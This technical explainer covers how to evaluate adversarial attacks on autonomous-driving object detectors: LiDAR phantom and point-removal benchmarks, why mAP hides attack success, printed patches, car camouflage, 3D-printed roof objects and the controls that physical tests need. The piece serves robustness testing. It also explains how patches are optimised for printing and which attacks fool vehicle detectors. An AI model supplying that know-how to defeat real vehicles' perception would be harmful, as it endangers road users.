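Researchers can use hardware measurements to simulate an attack on thousands of recordings without setting up a laser each time. Zhang and colleagues published the largest such test of LiDAR detectors, *ATLAS*, in June 2026. It includes the detector mentioned earlier, which kept its clean mAP while accepting half of the phantom vehicles. Any benchmark that averages over many objects can produce the same mismatch, and the *ATLAS* results are detailed enough to show how this happens.

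### Twelve attacked copies of the same drives

The benchmark builds on the Waymo Open Dataset, which the robotaxi company Waymo recorded in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, 202 of them reserved for validation. Zhang and colleagues used 195 validation scenes and made twelve attacked copies of them, which total more than 460,000 point clouds.

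Six copies contain phantom vehicles. The software takes the LiDAR points of a real vehicle from one recording and pastes them into another, 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car and up to 3 metres to either side. It then calculates which laser beams the phantom would intercept, so that the phantom hides whatever is behind it and is hidden by anything nearer. Phantoms have 100 to 200 points in the easy setting, 300 to 500 in the medium one and 500 to 1,000 in the hard one. In three copies the phantom keeps a constant distance from the car, as if the attacker were driving alongside, and in the other three it stays at a fixed spot on the road as the car approaches.

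In the remaining six copies, the software picks a real vehicle, follows it and deletes 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide centred on it. The deletion rates come from the hardware tests by Sato and colleagues, although the XT32 lost far fewer points in a 60-degree sector than the 90% deleted in the simulation.

Each drive alternates between 32 clean frames and 32 attacked ones, or 3.2 seconds of each. A 20-second drive has about 198 frames, of which 96 are attacked, so slightly more than half of the test data is clean.

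Zhang and colleagues scored each copy by ASR and mAP. For ASR, the IoU threshold of 0.7 for hidden vehicles also applies to phantoms, so a phantom counts as a success for the attacker if any predicted box overlaps it by at least that much. For mAP, they used Waymo's rules, set out in *3D Detection*, which average over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, with an IoU threshold of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for the other two.

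The table shows the nine detectors in order of clean mAP. The phantom columns are for the hard setting with the phantom fixed to the road.

| Detector | Frames used | Clean mAP | mAP, phantom | ASR, phantom | mAP, 20° removed | ASR, 20° removed | ASR, 60° removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 0.32 | 62.4 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 0.37 | 64.9 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
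| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 0.33 | 65.1 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 0.45 | 65.8 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 0.34 | 66.0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 71.8 | 0.37 | 70.9 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 0.54 | 70.7 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 0.46 | 71.0 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 71.4 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

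The phantoms left the PTT detector's score unchanged. CenterPoint lost only 3.3 points of mAP when the software deleted a 20-degree sector, although it missed almost every targeted vehicle.

That ASR of 1.00 follows almost directly from the simulation. At 20 degrees the software deletes every point in the sector, so a detector that uses a single LiDAR frame usually has nothing left of the target to detect. LoGoNet's result is more informative because it missed every target even though it also had undisturbed camera images in which the vehicle was still visible. It uses the images to refine what the LiDAR shows, without checking whether the two sensors agree.

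### Why mAP barely moves

Sun and colleagues count 6.1 million vehicle labels in about 230,000 frames, or about 27 vehicles per frame. The removal attack targets one vehicle, in at most 48% of frames. Even if it always succeeds, the share of all vehicles that it hides is only

$$q = \frac{0.48}{27} \approx 1.8\%.$$

If a detector loses a share $q$ of the vehicles that it would otherwise have found, its recall shrinks by a factor of $1-q$ at every confidence threshold, while its precision hardly changes. The area under the curve shrinks by about the same factor:

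$$\mathrm{AP}_{\text{attacked}} \approx (1-q)\,\mathrm{AP}_{\text{clean}}.$$

Suppose CenterPoint's average precision for vehicles is close to its overall score of 65.7. If it missed every vehicle targeted by the attack, its vehicle score would fall to about 64.5. The overall score (mAP) would fall by only 0.4 points, because pedestrians and cyclists make up the other two-thirds of it.

CenterPoint lost 3.3 points, about eight times as much. Even this modest drop in mAP probably comes mostly from other objects that happened to be in the deleted sector. Twenty degrees is an eighteenth of the full circle, and traffic tends to cluster in the directions the road runs.

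For phantoms, the calculation concerns false detections. The Waymo validation set has 39,987 frames, according to *Scalable Scene Flow from Point Clouds in the Real World* (2021). About 19,400 of them would contain a phantom on this schedule, and a detector that accepts half would report 9,700 false vehicles. At 27 vehicles per frame, the same recordings contain about 1.08 million real ones. If the detector finds three-quarters of them and makes no other errors, its precision falls from 100% to

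$$\frac{810{,}000}{810{,}000 + 9{,}700} \approx 98.8\%.$$

This would cost about one point of average precision for vehicles and a third of a point of mAP.

The loss can be smaller still, because average precision depends on how confident the detector is in its false detections compared with its correct ones. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten real objects and ten predictions, one of them false. If the false prediction has the highest confidence, the score is 0.81. If it has the lowest, the score is 0.90, the same as without it. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) likewise notes that a false detection has no effect on the score if it ranks below the last correct one. A car would still respond to that detection if its confidence threshold were low enough.

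Many of the phantom detections would also pass a high confidence threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that, for most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the phantom detections had a confidence above 0.7.

### When mAP gets the order of attacks wrong

Besides understating an attack, mAP can mislead testers who use it to compare attacks. In *ATLAS*, widening the deleted sector from 20 to 60 degrees lowered CenterPoint's mAP further, from 62.4 to 60.7, but ASR also fell, from 1.00 to 0.77. The wider attack was worse at hiding its target but did more damage to the detection of surrounding traffic.

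There is a similar mismatch between mAP and attack success with phantoms. PTT had an mAP of 74.7 with hard phantoms that kept a constant distance from the car and 74.9 with hard phantoms fixed to the road, but it accepted 35% of the first kind and 50% of the second. A phantom that stays 15 to 20 metres away probably blocks the view of more real objects, which would lower mAP even when the detector rejects the phantom.

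Waymo's scoring rules can also hide a successful attack, because they ignore labelled boxes that contain no LiDAR points. This is sensible for clean data, since a detector can't be expected to find an object that the sensor never registered. But if a tester counts the points after an attack has deleted them, a vehicle that has lost all its points no longer counts as a miss. The tester has to use the original point cloud to decide which boxes to score.

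In other tests, mAP makes an attack look more successful than it is. *BadDet+* (2026) examines backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a detector's training so that a chosen pattern later makes it miss objects. One earlier attack lowered the mAP of the detector FCOS to 4.89, but its ASR was only 29%. Against DINO, a similarly low mAP of 0.19 came with an ASR of 98%.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which an attack reduced mAP almost to zero without any person going completely undetected. An attack can break a pedestrian's box into several smaller ones, or shrink it to the upper body. None of the new boxes reaches an IoU of 0.5, so the scorer records a missed pedestrian and one or more false detections.

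They propose a stricter score that counts an image as a success for the attacker only if at least one person in it has no overlapping box. This removes the near misses, but it may also credit the detector with finding a hidden pedestrian whenever a neighbour's box touches them. It also counts images, not people. If each person independently has a 5% chance of going undetected, the attack succeeds on 5% of images with one person and about 40% of images with ten. A tester who uses this score therefore has to state how crowded the images were.

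### Better detectors and phantom vehicles

The detectors with the best clean scores in *ATLAS* were better at resisting removal attacks but more easily fooled by phantoms. When 60 degrees of the sensor data were deleted, PTT missed 50% of the targets and CenterPoint missed 77%. When hard phantoms were fixed to the road, PTT accepted 50% of them as real objects and CenterPoint accepted 32%. Zhang and colleagues ranked all nine detectors by their average resistance to each kind of attack and found that the two rankings were nearly opposite ($R^2 = 0.87$).

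The number of frames a detector uses explains its vulnerability to phantoms at least as well as greater accuracy does. The five single-frame detectors accepted 32% to 37% of these phantoms, even though their clean scores range from 65.7 to 74.0. The four that combine several frames accepted 45% to 54%. DSVT has a much better clean score than CenterPoint-4f but accepted fewer phantoms.

The multi-frame detectors are also closely related. MSF and PTT both refine candidate boxes from CenterPoint-4f, so a phantom that fools CenterPoint-4f is more likely to fool the other three. Including CenterPoint itself, five of the nine entries belong to one family.

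Some of the reversal could come from the scoring. A detector that places its boxes more accurately will more often reach an IoU of 0.7 with a phantom, so its ASR for phantoms will be higher. A less accurate detector might report the same phantom with an IoU of 0.6, which *ATLAS* would count as a failed attack. With real vehicles, accurate boxes lower the ASR. Similarly, a detector that is more likely to report a vehicle from a few points will report more phantoms and miss fewer real vehicles. A fair comparison would set every detector to the same rate of false detections on clean data and repeat the scoring at a lower IoU threshold.

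DSVT's clean score also needs checking. It lost 1.9 points of mAP in the easiest phantom setting, where seven of the other eight detectors lost at most 0.4. Its score in that setting, 72.1, equals its clean score under Waymo's alternative measure, which also accounts for the direction each box faces. The clean and attacked scores may therefore have been calculated differently.

### Training with pasted objects

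Zhang and colleagues suggest that a common training method leads detectors to accept phantoms. Developers often copy the LiDAR points of labelled objects and paste them into other scenes to give the detector more examples of each class. The pasted objects can appear in ways that a real scan could not produce, such as in full behind a wall. The detector learns to report them anyway, and a phantom vehicle looks much the same.

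They compared this explanation with another, that a detector's memory of earlier frames carries a phantom into later ones. They added a memory module to PHiM, trained both versions on a twentieth of the Waymo data and tested them on a fifth of the attacked data. The module raised clean mAP from 48.97 to 54.28 and slightly lowered the ASR for removal at every sector width. It raised the ASR for phantoms in five of the six settings, and the average increase across all six was 2.4 percentage points. In the two hard settings, the changes were −0.6 and +0.6 points.

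Zhang and colleagues argue that errors building up over time are unlikely to explain the increase, because the memory in this design covers only parts of a single frame. They take this as support for the pasting explanation. But both versions of the detector were trained with pasted objects, so the experiment did not test whether pasting caused the increase. The module also made PHiM considerably more accurate overall, and PHiM may have become more likely to report vehicles whether or not they were real. Because the experiment used only one detector and the changes were so small, the result is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

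*Real-Aug* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared CenterPoint detectors trained on nuScenes with and without pasting, although not under attack. With pasting, the detector found more bicycles but also reported more that were not there. This supports the idea that pasting makes a detector report objects on weaker evidence.

Their figures also give a reason to doubt that the effect carries over to cars, which matters because the *ATLAS* phantoms are vehicles. Pasting increased the share of the scene that bicycles occupied about nineteenfold, because bicycles are rare in the recordings, but it increased the share for cars by only 1%. However, *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (2024) reports that pasting made detectors trained on Waymo less accurate at finding cars in nuScenes. Pasting can evidently change how a detector handles cars, but lower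 accuracy on a new dataset doesn't show that the detector accepts phantoms.

Comparing four versions of one detector, trained with and without pasting and each with and without memory, would settle the question much better. If pasting is the cause, the versions trained without it should accept fewer phantoms when all four have the same rate of false detections on clean data.

### Recent detectors under other attacks

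A second study found no such reversal. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, July 2026) compared two recent detectors, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, with two older ones, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and concluded that the recent detectors are as vulnerable as the older ones. The table shows how much of its average precision for cars each detector lost on nuScenes.

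| Detector | Clean mAP | Points added | Points shifted | Points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | 35.9 | 85.4% | 10.0% | 25.9% |
| CenterPoint (older) | 58.0 | 3.9% | 65.5% | 15.1% |
| PillarNeSt (recent) | 66.9 | 32.2% | 20.2% | 24.6% |
| FocalFormer3D (recent) | 70.5 | 7.8% | 38.9% | 20.6% |

Here the detector with the lowest clean score was by far the worst at handling added points, the opposite of the pattern in *ATLAS*. But the two studies added points in different ways. In *ATLAS*, the added points form complete phantom vehicles where there are none. Chandorkar and colleagues used an attack that adds points to the existing cloud to make the detector less confident about real objects. Resistance to one attack is little evidence of resistance to the other, and a report that mentions only "point injection" doesn't distinguish between them.

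How a detector groups points explains some of the results in the table. PointPillars and PillarNeSt divide the scene into vertical columns, while the other two use smaller three-dimensional cells. Moving a point slightly often leaves it in the same column, so the move has little effect on the detector. Extra points have more effect because the detector combines all the points in a column into one summary. An earlier paper, *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022), is consistent with this explanation. It tested eight detectors and found that those with cells withstood shifted points better than those that process each point individually.

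These losses show up clearly in average precision because the attacks can affect every object in the scene. An attack on one vehicle would barely have changed it. The overall score still doesn't show where the losses occurred. Chandorkar and colleagues split the objects by distance and found that shifting the points hid objects within 20 metres about as effectively as those farther away, although nearby objects return many more points.

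The attacks in the table require full access to the detector. The one black-box attack in the study lowered average precision by less than 3% in nearly every case, and Chandorkar and colleagues describe the detectors as robust to black-box attack. One method is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. The *ATLAS* phantoms need no access to the detector either, and they succeeded up to 54% of the time.

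### Four numbers for one attack

*ATLAS* does not compare its removal rates with results from the same trials without the attack. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful when there is no matching box, and they state no exception for vehicles that the detector would have missed anyway. One of their graphs starts from a success rate of zero before the attack, which could reflect such an exception or just a convention.

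The comparison matters most for ranking detectors. If one detector misses 35% of the targets without any attack and another misses 20%, the second will appear more robust even against an attack that does nothing. This could explain some of PTT's advantage over CenterPoint under removal.

Let $A$ be the ASR and $m$ the miss rate on the same objects without the attack. If the attack never makes a missed object visible, the share of detectable objects that it hides is

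$$\frac{A-m}{1-m}.$$

With an ASR of 50% and a miss rate of 20%, the result is 37.5%. With an ASR of 100%, the result is 100% whatever the miss rate. The missing comparison therefore hardly affects the 20-degree results but could change the 60-degree results considerably.

Chandorkar and colleagues exclude objects that the detector missed on clean data, which lowers the ASR in most cases. They also count a correct detection as hidden if its confidence falls below 0.15, which raises the ASR. On Waymo, their ASR differed from the standard one by at most 0.02. Because the two changes have opposite effects, this small net difference doesn't show that either effect is small.

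*ATLAS-nuScenes*, a version of the benchmark built on nuScenes, contains only attacked frames, and its sample code counts every missing box as a success. This makes it easy to forget to compare the results with those on clean frames. Testers can get the clean frames from nuScenes and run the detector on them too. Success rates from *ATLAS-nuScenes* are not comparable with those from the Waymo version because it requires an IoU of only 0.3.

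The most informative record pairs the two runs for each target. Here is an invented example with 200 vehicles:

| | Found under attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Found without attack** | 88 | 82 |
| **Missed without attack** | 2 | 28 |

The ASR is 55% (110 of 200), and the miss rate without the attack is 15% (30 of 200). The attack hid 82 of the 170 vehicles that the detector found without it, or 48%. The formula gives 47% because it doesn't account for the two vehicles that the detector found only under attack.

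A tester should therefore report clean mAP, mAP under attack, the ASR on the targeted objects, and the miss rate on those objects without the attack. The two mAP figures show how good the detector is in general and how much the attack disturbs everything else in the scene. The other two show the attack's effect on the target. For phantoms, the tester should replace the miss rate with the rate at which the detector reports a vehicle in the same place without the phantom.

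All four depend on settings that must be reported with them, including the IoU and confidence thresholds and the share of frames under attack. In *ATLAS-nuScenes*, only about a fifth of the original frames are under attack, so mAP over the full recordings would dilute the attack's effect even more than in the Waymo version. Even if mAP is calculated only on attacked frames, the target is still one vehicle among many in the average.

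If the attack affects the whole image, error counts can also make the fall in mAP easier to interpret. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports that its attack on detectors for radar images of the ground made one of them miss 41% of objects and produce about one false detection per image. An operator can judge the consequences of those errors more easily than the consequences of a given drop in mAP.

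## Testing printed patches, camouflage and shaped objects

An opponent can hide an object from a detector without touching the sensor or its data. A sticker on a road sign, a patterned wrap on a car or an odd-looking object on its roof may be enough. Like the LiDAR tests, tests of these attacks need results for the same target without the attack. They also need a control for obstruction alone, because a large sticker makes a sign harder to recognise whatever its pattern.

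### How software computes a patch

To compute an adversarial patch, software pastes a starting image into a photograph, runs a detector on the result and records the detector's confidence in the target object. It then calculates how that confidence would change if each pixel of the patch became slightly lighter or darker, adjusts the pixels to lower the confidence, and repeats this thousands of times. Attacks on image files usually limit how far each pixel may change, whereas a patch can have any colours but is limited in size and must sit somewhere an attacker could put it.

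A pattern computed for one photograph tends to fail as soon as the camera moves. Attackers therefore average over many views, a method known as expectation over transformations. Let $x$ be an image, $p$ the patch, $\tau$ a random combination of size, angle and lighting, and $A(x,p,\tau)$ the image with the patch in it under those conditions. The software looks for

$$\hat p = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[L\big(f(A(x,p,\tau))\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(p) + \mu\,\mathrm{NPS}(p),$$

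where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of patches of the permitted size and $L$ is low when the detector $f$ fails to report the target. The other two terms are for printing. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine speckle that a printer or a distant camera would blur. The non-printability score (NPS) adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour that the printer can produce. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much these terms count.

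Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used an objective of this kind, without the NPS term, against two detectors at once. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 29.3 with their patch on the objects in each image, and 37.8 when they left out the TV term, so the smoother patch was more effective even in image files, without any printing.

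The average covers only the views the attacker simulated. A patch computed for angles up to 20 degrees may have no effect at 60, so a tester who tries it only at 60 degrees learns little about how dangerous it is from the front.

### From the image file to the camera

A printed patch covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. If a 25-centimetre patch appears 25 pixels wide at 10 metres, it is only 5 pixels wide at 50 metres, and half that if it faces 60 degrees away from the camera. Motion also blurs the pattern. If the same camera turns at 20 degrees a second during a 10-millisecond exposure, the image smears by about 3.5 pixels, which would wipe out most of a five-pixel pattern.

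Colours also change when a patch is printed and placed outdoors. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, shade lowers the contrast, and a glossy surface reflects the sky. A patch pasted into an image file undergoes none of these changes unless the tester simulates them.

*REAP*, a 2023 paper by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, measured how much this matters for road signs. The researchers worked out the perspective and lighting of 14,651 signs in real street photographs, so that software could draw any patch realistically onto them. They checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch. For comparison, they ran a simpler kind of test common in earlier work, which puts a patch on a clean drawing of a sign, rotates the drawing by up to 15 degrees and pastes it onto a random background.

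The table shows how often the patches made a detector miss or mislabel a sign that it had recognised without the patch.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, simple test | Faster R-CNN, realistic | YOLOF, simple test | YOLOF, realistic | DINO, simple test | DINO, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 cm | 73.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| 25 × 51 cm | 88.3% | 56.1% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 72.6% | 38.4% |
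| Two of 25 × 51 cm | 99.6% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple test overstated the attack's success rate every time, by 13 to 50 percentage points. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct this, because the types of sign most vulnerable in one test were not reliably the most vulnerable in the other. Lighting made the largest difference. Leaving out only the lighting adjustment raised the success rate by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

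Even the realistic figures could overstate or understate the effect of the patches themselves. The two large patches would cover about 37% of a stop sign 91 centimetres across. Hingun and colleagues compared patched signs with bare ones, so their main results don't show how much of the 82% to 86% comes from covering the sign. The figures could also be too low because the researchers used one patch for all signs of a type. In their tests on detectors trained to resist patches, using a separate patch for each sign raised the success rate against Faster R-CNN from 5% to 16%.

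An earlier collection, APRICOT (2020), consists of about 1,000 photographs of real scenes containing printed patches, so it captures the effects of printer, light and camera without simulating them. Testers cannot use it to test a new pattern, or the same pattern in another place, because the patches in the photographs are fixed.

### What a random pattern does

In a simulator, the tester can change the pattern and keep everything else in the scene the same. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, did this with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, for 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors. In the main tests, on vehicles and people, each attack appears on three objects, in ten kinds of weather, from two camera heights, eight directions and five distances, at three locations:

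$$3 \times 10 \times 2 \times 8 \times 5 \times 3 = 7{,}200 \text{ images}.$$

They rendered the same views with the unaltered objects and with a random pattern on them. Their success rate is the share of the detector's score on the unaltered objects that the attack removes, without subtracting the effect of the random pattern. The table compares the attacks with the random pattern for vehicles, using recall. ACTIVE, one of the strongest attacks in the benchmark, is a camouflage pattern for a whole car.

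| Detector | Recall, unaltered | Recall, random pattern | Recall, ACTIVE | Loss to random pattern | Loss to ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6 | 47.9 | 26.8 | 43% | 68% |
| DETR | 74.6 | 32.8 | 23.2 | 56% | 69% |
| VarifocalNet | 97.7 | 80.2 | 48.6 | 18% | 50% |
| DINO | 97.5 | 89.5 | 88.3 | 8% | 9% |
| YOLOv8 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 90.3 | 6% | 7% |

Without the random pattern, ACTIVE would seem to have beaten DETR by clever design. In fact, most of the loss would have occurred with a meaningless pattern, presumably because the detector had seen few cars with such paintwork. VarifocalNet is different, since ACTIVE removed nearly three times as much of its recall as the random pattern did. Against Faster R-CNN, five of the eight attack patterns did less damage than the random one. (Some had a different original purpose, such as making software misjudge distances.)

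The mix of conditions also changes the result. Lian and colleagues ran a smaller test without rain, snow, fog, darkness or distant vehicles. In that test, the detector YOLOv7 scored 93 on unaltered cars, 85 with a random pattern and 41 with ACTIVE. Over the full set of conditions, its mAP was 90.6, 77.4 and 76.2 respectively. ACTIVE's advantage over a random pattern was thus 44 points in the smaller test but only about one point over the full set. Against PVT, a transformer-based detector, the advantage grew from 27 points to 36. These changes are approximate because the two tests may not use exactly the same scoring rule. Against YOLOv7, an opponent who can wait for a clear day and a nearby camera would get results closer to the 41.

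Attacks on the detection of people had much less effect. For ten of them, the median loss across the 48 detectors was between 0% and 7%. Many of these patterns began as flat patches for a person facing the camera, and their effect depends on where they are placed. The detector CornerNet found 74% of people when a pattern called AdvTexture covered the whole figure, 81% when it covered only the front, and 87% with a random pattern. With VarifocalNet, AdvTexture on the front alone had no more effect than the random pattern, so a tester who placed it only there would have underestimated it.

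PADetBench loads the patterns into the simulator as image files, so they appear without printing errors, creases or dirt. Measuring how much these flaws matter requires tests with a real object.

### A car in full camouflage

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped a Peugeot 307 in matte film printed with an adversarial pattern. They photographed the car 394 times, with and without the wrap, facing in four directions, from two distances on the ground and from a rooftop about two storeys up. The table shows how often three detectors missed the car without and then with the pattern, alongside earlier results from a simulation and a 1:24 scale model.

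| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

The camouflage was much less effective on the real car than in the simulation. Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of the simulated images, in which YOLOv5 missed 29% of the cars even without camouflage. A car that it barely detects is easier to hide. But even among cars that it would otherwise have detected, the camouflage hid about 43% in the simulation and 14% in reality.

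Some of the smaller changes may have nothing to do with the pattern. Two other detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, missed the wrapped car less often than the bare one, by 1.4 and 3.2 percentage points. The two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart, which Di and colleagues name as a possible cause. If differences in light and camera position can lower the miss rate by 3 points, they could also explain RT-DETR's 2.5-point increase. YOLOv5's 13-point increase is harder to explain that way. However, the study did not test a wrap with a random pattern, so the increase may be due to unusual paintwork in general rather than this pattern.

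The test may also understate what camouflage can do. The pattern was designed to fool an older detector, YOLOv3, on a different model of car. The researchers had to stretch it to fit the Peugeot and enlarge it from the scale model, and they left the windows, wheels and lights uncovered. They did not report results for YOLOv3, which would have helped show whether the wrap failed because the pattern works poorly on newer detectors or because stretching and printing degraded it.

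Two further findings lack a comparison with the bare car. In 200 photographs taken towards evening, YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car only 7.6% of the time and SSD never missed it. Di and colleagues take this as a sign that dim light weakens the pattern, but SSD missed even the bare car 14.1% of the time by day, so the evening photographs were probably easier for some other reason. In images from a drone, detectors labelled the wrapped car a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. These detectors learned from the everyday photographs in COCO, so they might also mislabel a bare car seen from directly above.

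### Shaped objects and LiDAR

A printed pattern has little effect on a LiDAR, which mainly measures shape. An attacker can instead use much the same method to compute a shape that disturbs the point cloud. The software starts with a sphere on a car's roof, calculates where the laser beams would hit it, and moves points on its surface to lower the detector's confidence that a car is there. A penalty on jagged surfaces keeps the object printable.

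Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, tested shaped objects using a plain sphere as a control. They computed the shapes on KITTI recordings, then tested them on CARLA data. The table shows the share of average precision that four detectors lost. The shaped object in the table comes from one of two similar methods the researchers proposed.

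| Detector | KITTI, sphere | KITTI, shaped object | CARLA, sphere | CARLA, shaped object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 35.2% | 48.3% | 56.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 38.7% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.5% | 47.0% | 46.1% |

On KITTI, the computed shape did clearly more damage than the sphere. On the CARLA data, the losses were larger, but for three of the four detectors the sphere did as much damage or slightly more. For those three, only the effect of having any large object on the roof transferred, so the last column alone could make the attack seem to transfer better than it did.

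Cheng and colleagues also 3D-printed an object, put it on a small car and scanned it with a real LiDAR. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate. Their simulations set the strength of every laser echo to zero to isolate the effect of shape. Real detectors often use echo strength, so the material of a printed object could make it more or less effective than it was in simulation.

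### Altered signs in fog and glare

Rain, fog or low sun can occur at the same time as an attack, and their effects may add up, partly cancel or compound. Suppose a detector finds a stop sign in 95% of passes in clear air, 80% with a sticker on the sign and 70% in fog. If the losses of 15 and 25 points simply add up, it will find the stickered sign in fog 55% of the time. If the sticker and the fog each remove their share of detections independently, the figure is

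$$95\% \times \frac{80}{95} \times \frac{70}{95} \approx 59\%.$$

A measured rate of 35% would mean that the effects of the fog and the sticker compound, while a rate of 68% would mean that the fog had mostly washed out the sticker's pattern.

In the NIST study *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on simulated drives towards a stop sign and on recordings from a test vehicle. They averaged the detectors' confidence and measured how far the detectors disagreed. Poor light, for instance from fog or a low sun, had the greatest effect. Covering part of an object made the detectors disagree more, and performance dropped when this coincided with bad weather. All the effects grew with distance. Performance would drop under the combination whether the two effects add up or compound, so telling these apart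 requires tests with neither condition, each alone, and both conditions together.

The study also links detection to stopping distance. At 48 km/h and with a reaction time of one second, its formula gives a stopping distance of 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. In rain, the detector therefore has to recognise the sign from about twice as far away, where the sign appears half as wide and half as tall, and it has to see through the rain. Even if the effects on the detector are only additive, the risk of driving past the sign can rise much faster.

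For shaped objects, the results of Cheng and colleagues allow a direct check. They ran four simulated driving scenarios, such as a car cutting in, with and without random noise in the LiDAR data. These are the average mAP figures for the detector PointPillars:

| | No added noise | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Bare car | 58.5 | 66.0 |
| Plain sphere on the roof | 50.5 | 36.3 |
| Shaped object on the roof | 34.3 | 22.3 |

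Noise alone raised the score by 7.5 points, perhaps because noisy measurements are more like the real data the detector was trained on than the simulator's perfect ones are. The shaped object alone lowered the score by about 24 points. With both, the detector scored 22, compared with the roughly 42 it would have scored if the two effects had simply added up.

Noise and the sphere together should have given 58 but gave 36, a similar shortfall, so the computed shape was not the reason. The shaped object did 16 points more damage than the sphere without noise and 14 points more with it. The detector evidently has trouble with noisy data whenever something sits on the roof, and an attacker could exploit that without computing a shape. In PADetBench's camera results, once the test included bad weather and distant cars, ACTIVE lost nearly all its advantage over a random pattern against YOLOv7 but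 gained some against PVT, so testers cannot assume either outcome for a new attack.

### Controls for a physical test

A physical test therefore needs at least three versions of the target: bare, with a neutral pattern, and with the adversarial pattern. The neutral pattern must match the adversarial one in size, position and material. Suppose a detector misses the bare target in 5% of passes, the neutral version in 25% and the adversarial version in 45%. The adversarial version raises the miss rate by 40 percentage points over the bare target, but half of that increase comes from covering the surface with something unfamiliar.

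The total loss matters to a driver, who is in equal danger either way, but whoever has to fix the detector needs to know the split because the two parts may need different remedies. A defence that looks for adversarial patterns could recover at most the second 20 points, while training on partly covered and oddly painted objects might recover the first 20.

The choice of neutral pattern can change how much of the damage is attributed to the adversarial pattern. When Zhu and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on the Pascal VOC photographs, it scored 41.2 with patches of random noise, 35.9 with grey patches, 32.6 with white patches and 22.7 with their adversarial patch. The adversarial patch therefore lowered the score by 18.5 points compared with noise, but only 9.9 compared with white. It is safest to test several neutral patterns and report all the results. Zhu and colleagues do not give a score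 without any patch, so their comparison doesn't show the total damage. Their physical tests include photographs of both bare and patched objects, but no success counts.

Each version needs repeated passes at the same distances, angles and speeds. Testers can alternate the versions through the day so that a change in the light doesn't affect only one of them, as it could if the sessions were a week apart. This often takes more passes than testers expect. For an 80% chance of telling a miss rate of 25% from one of 45%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs nearly 90 independent passes with each version.

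When a printed patch fails, the tester has to find out whether the detector resisted it or the print was bad. One check is to photograph the print up close in even light, paste that photograph into the image files and rerun the digital test. If the patch no longer works, the printing ruined it, and the outdoor failure is no evidence that the detector is robust. If it still works, the loss comes from distance, angle, lighting or motion, which the tester can vary one at a time. The tester can also run the detector that the patch was computed against on the same outdoor footage. If the patch fools that detector but not the one under test, the print and its placement were good enough, but a patch computed for the detector under test might still work better.

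## Testing defences against an attacker who adapts

Most defences against adversarial patches add a step between the camera and the detector. Some look for a patch and paint over it, while others smooth or redraw the image so that the pattern loses its effect. A proper test of such a defence needs an adaptive attack, one designed to beat that particular defence. It is quicker to count how many patches that fool the bare detector still work with the defence on, but those patches were not designed to beat the defence. If the defence looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, an attacker who knows this can compute a smoother patch, and the test set may not contain any.

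### Gradient masking

Attack software usually adjusts an image using the gradient, which measures how the model's confidence changes with each pixel. A defence masks the gradient if it makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model.

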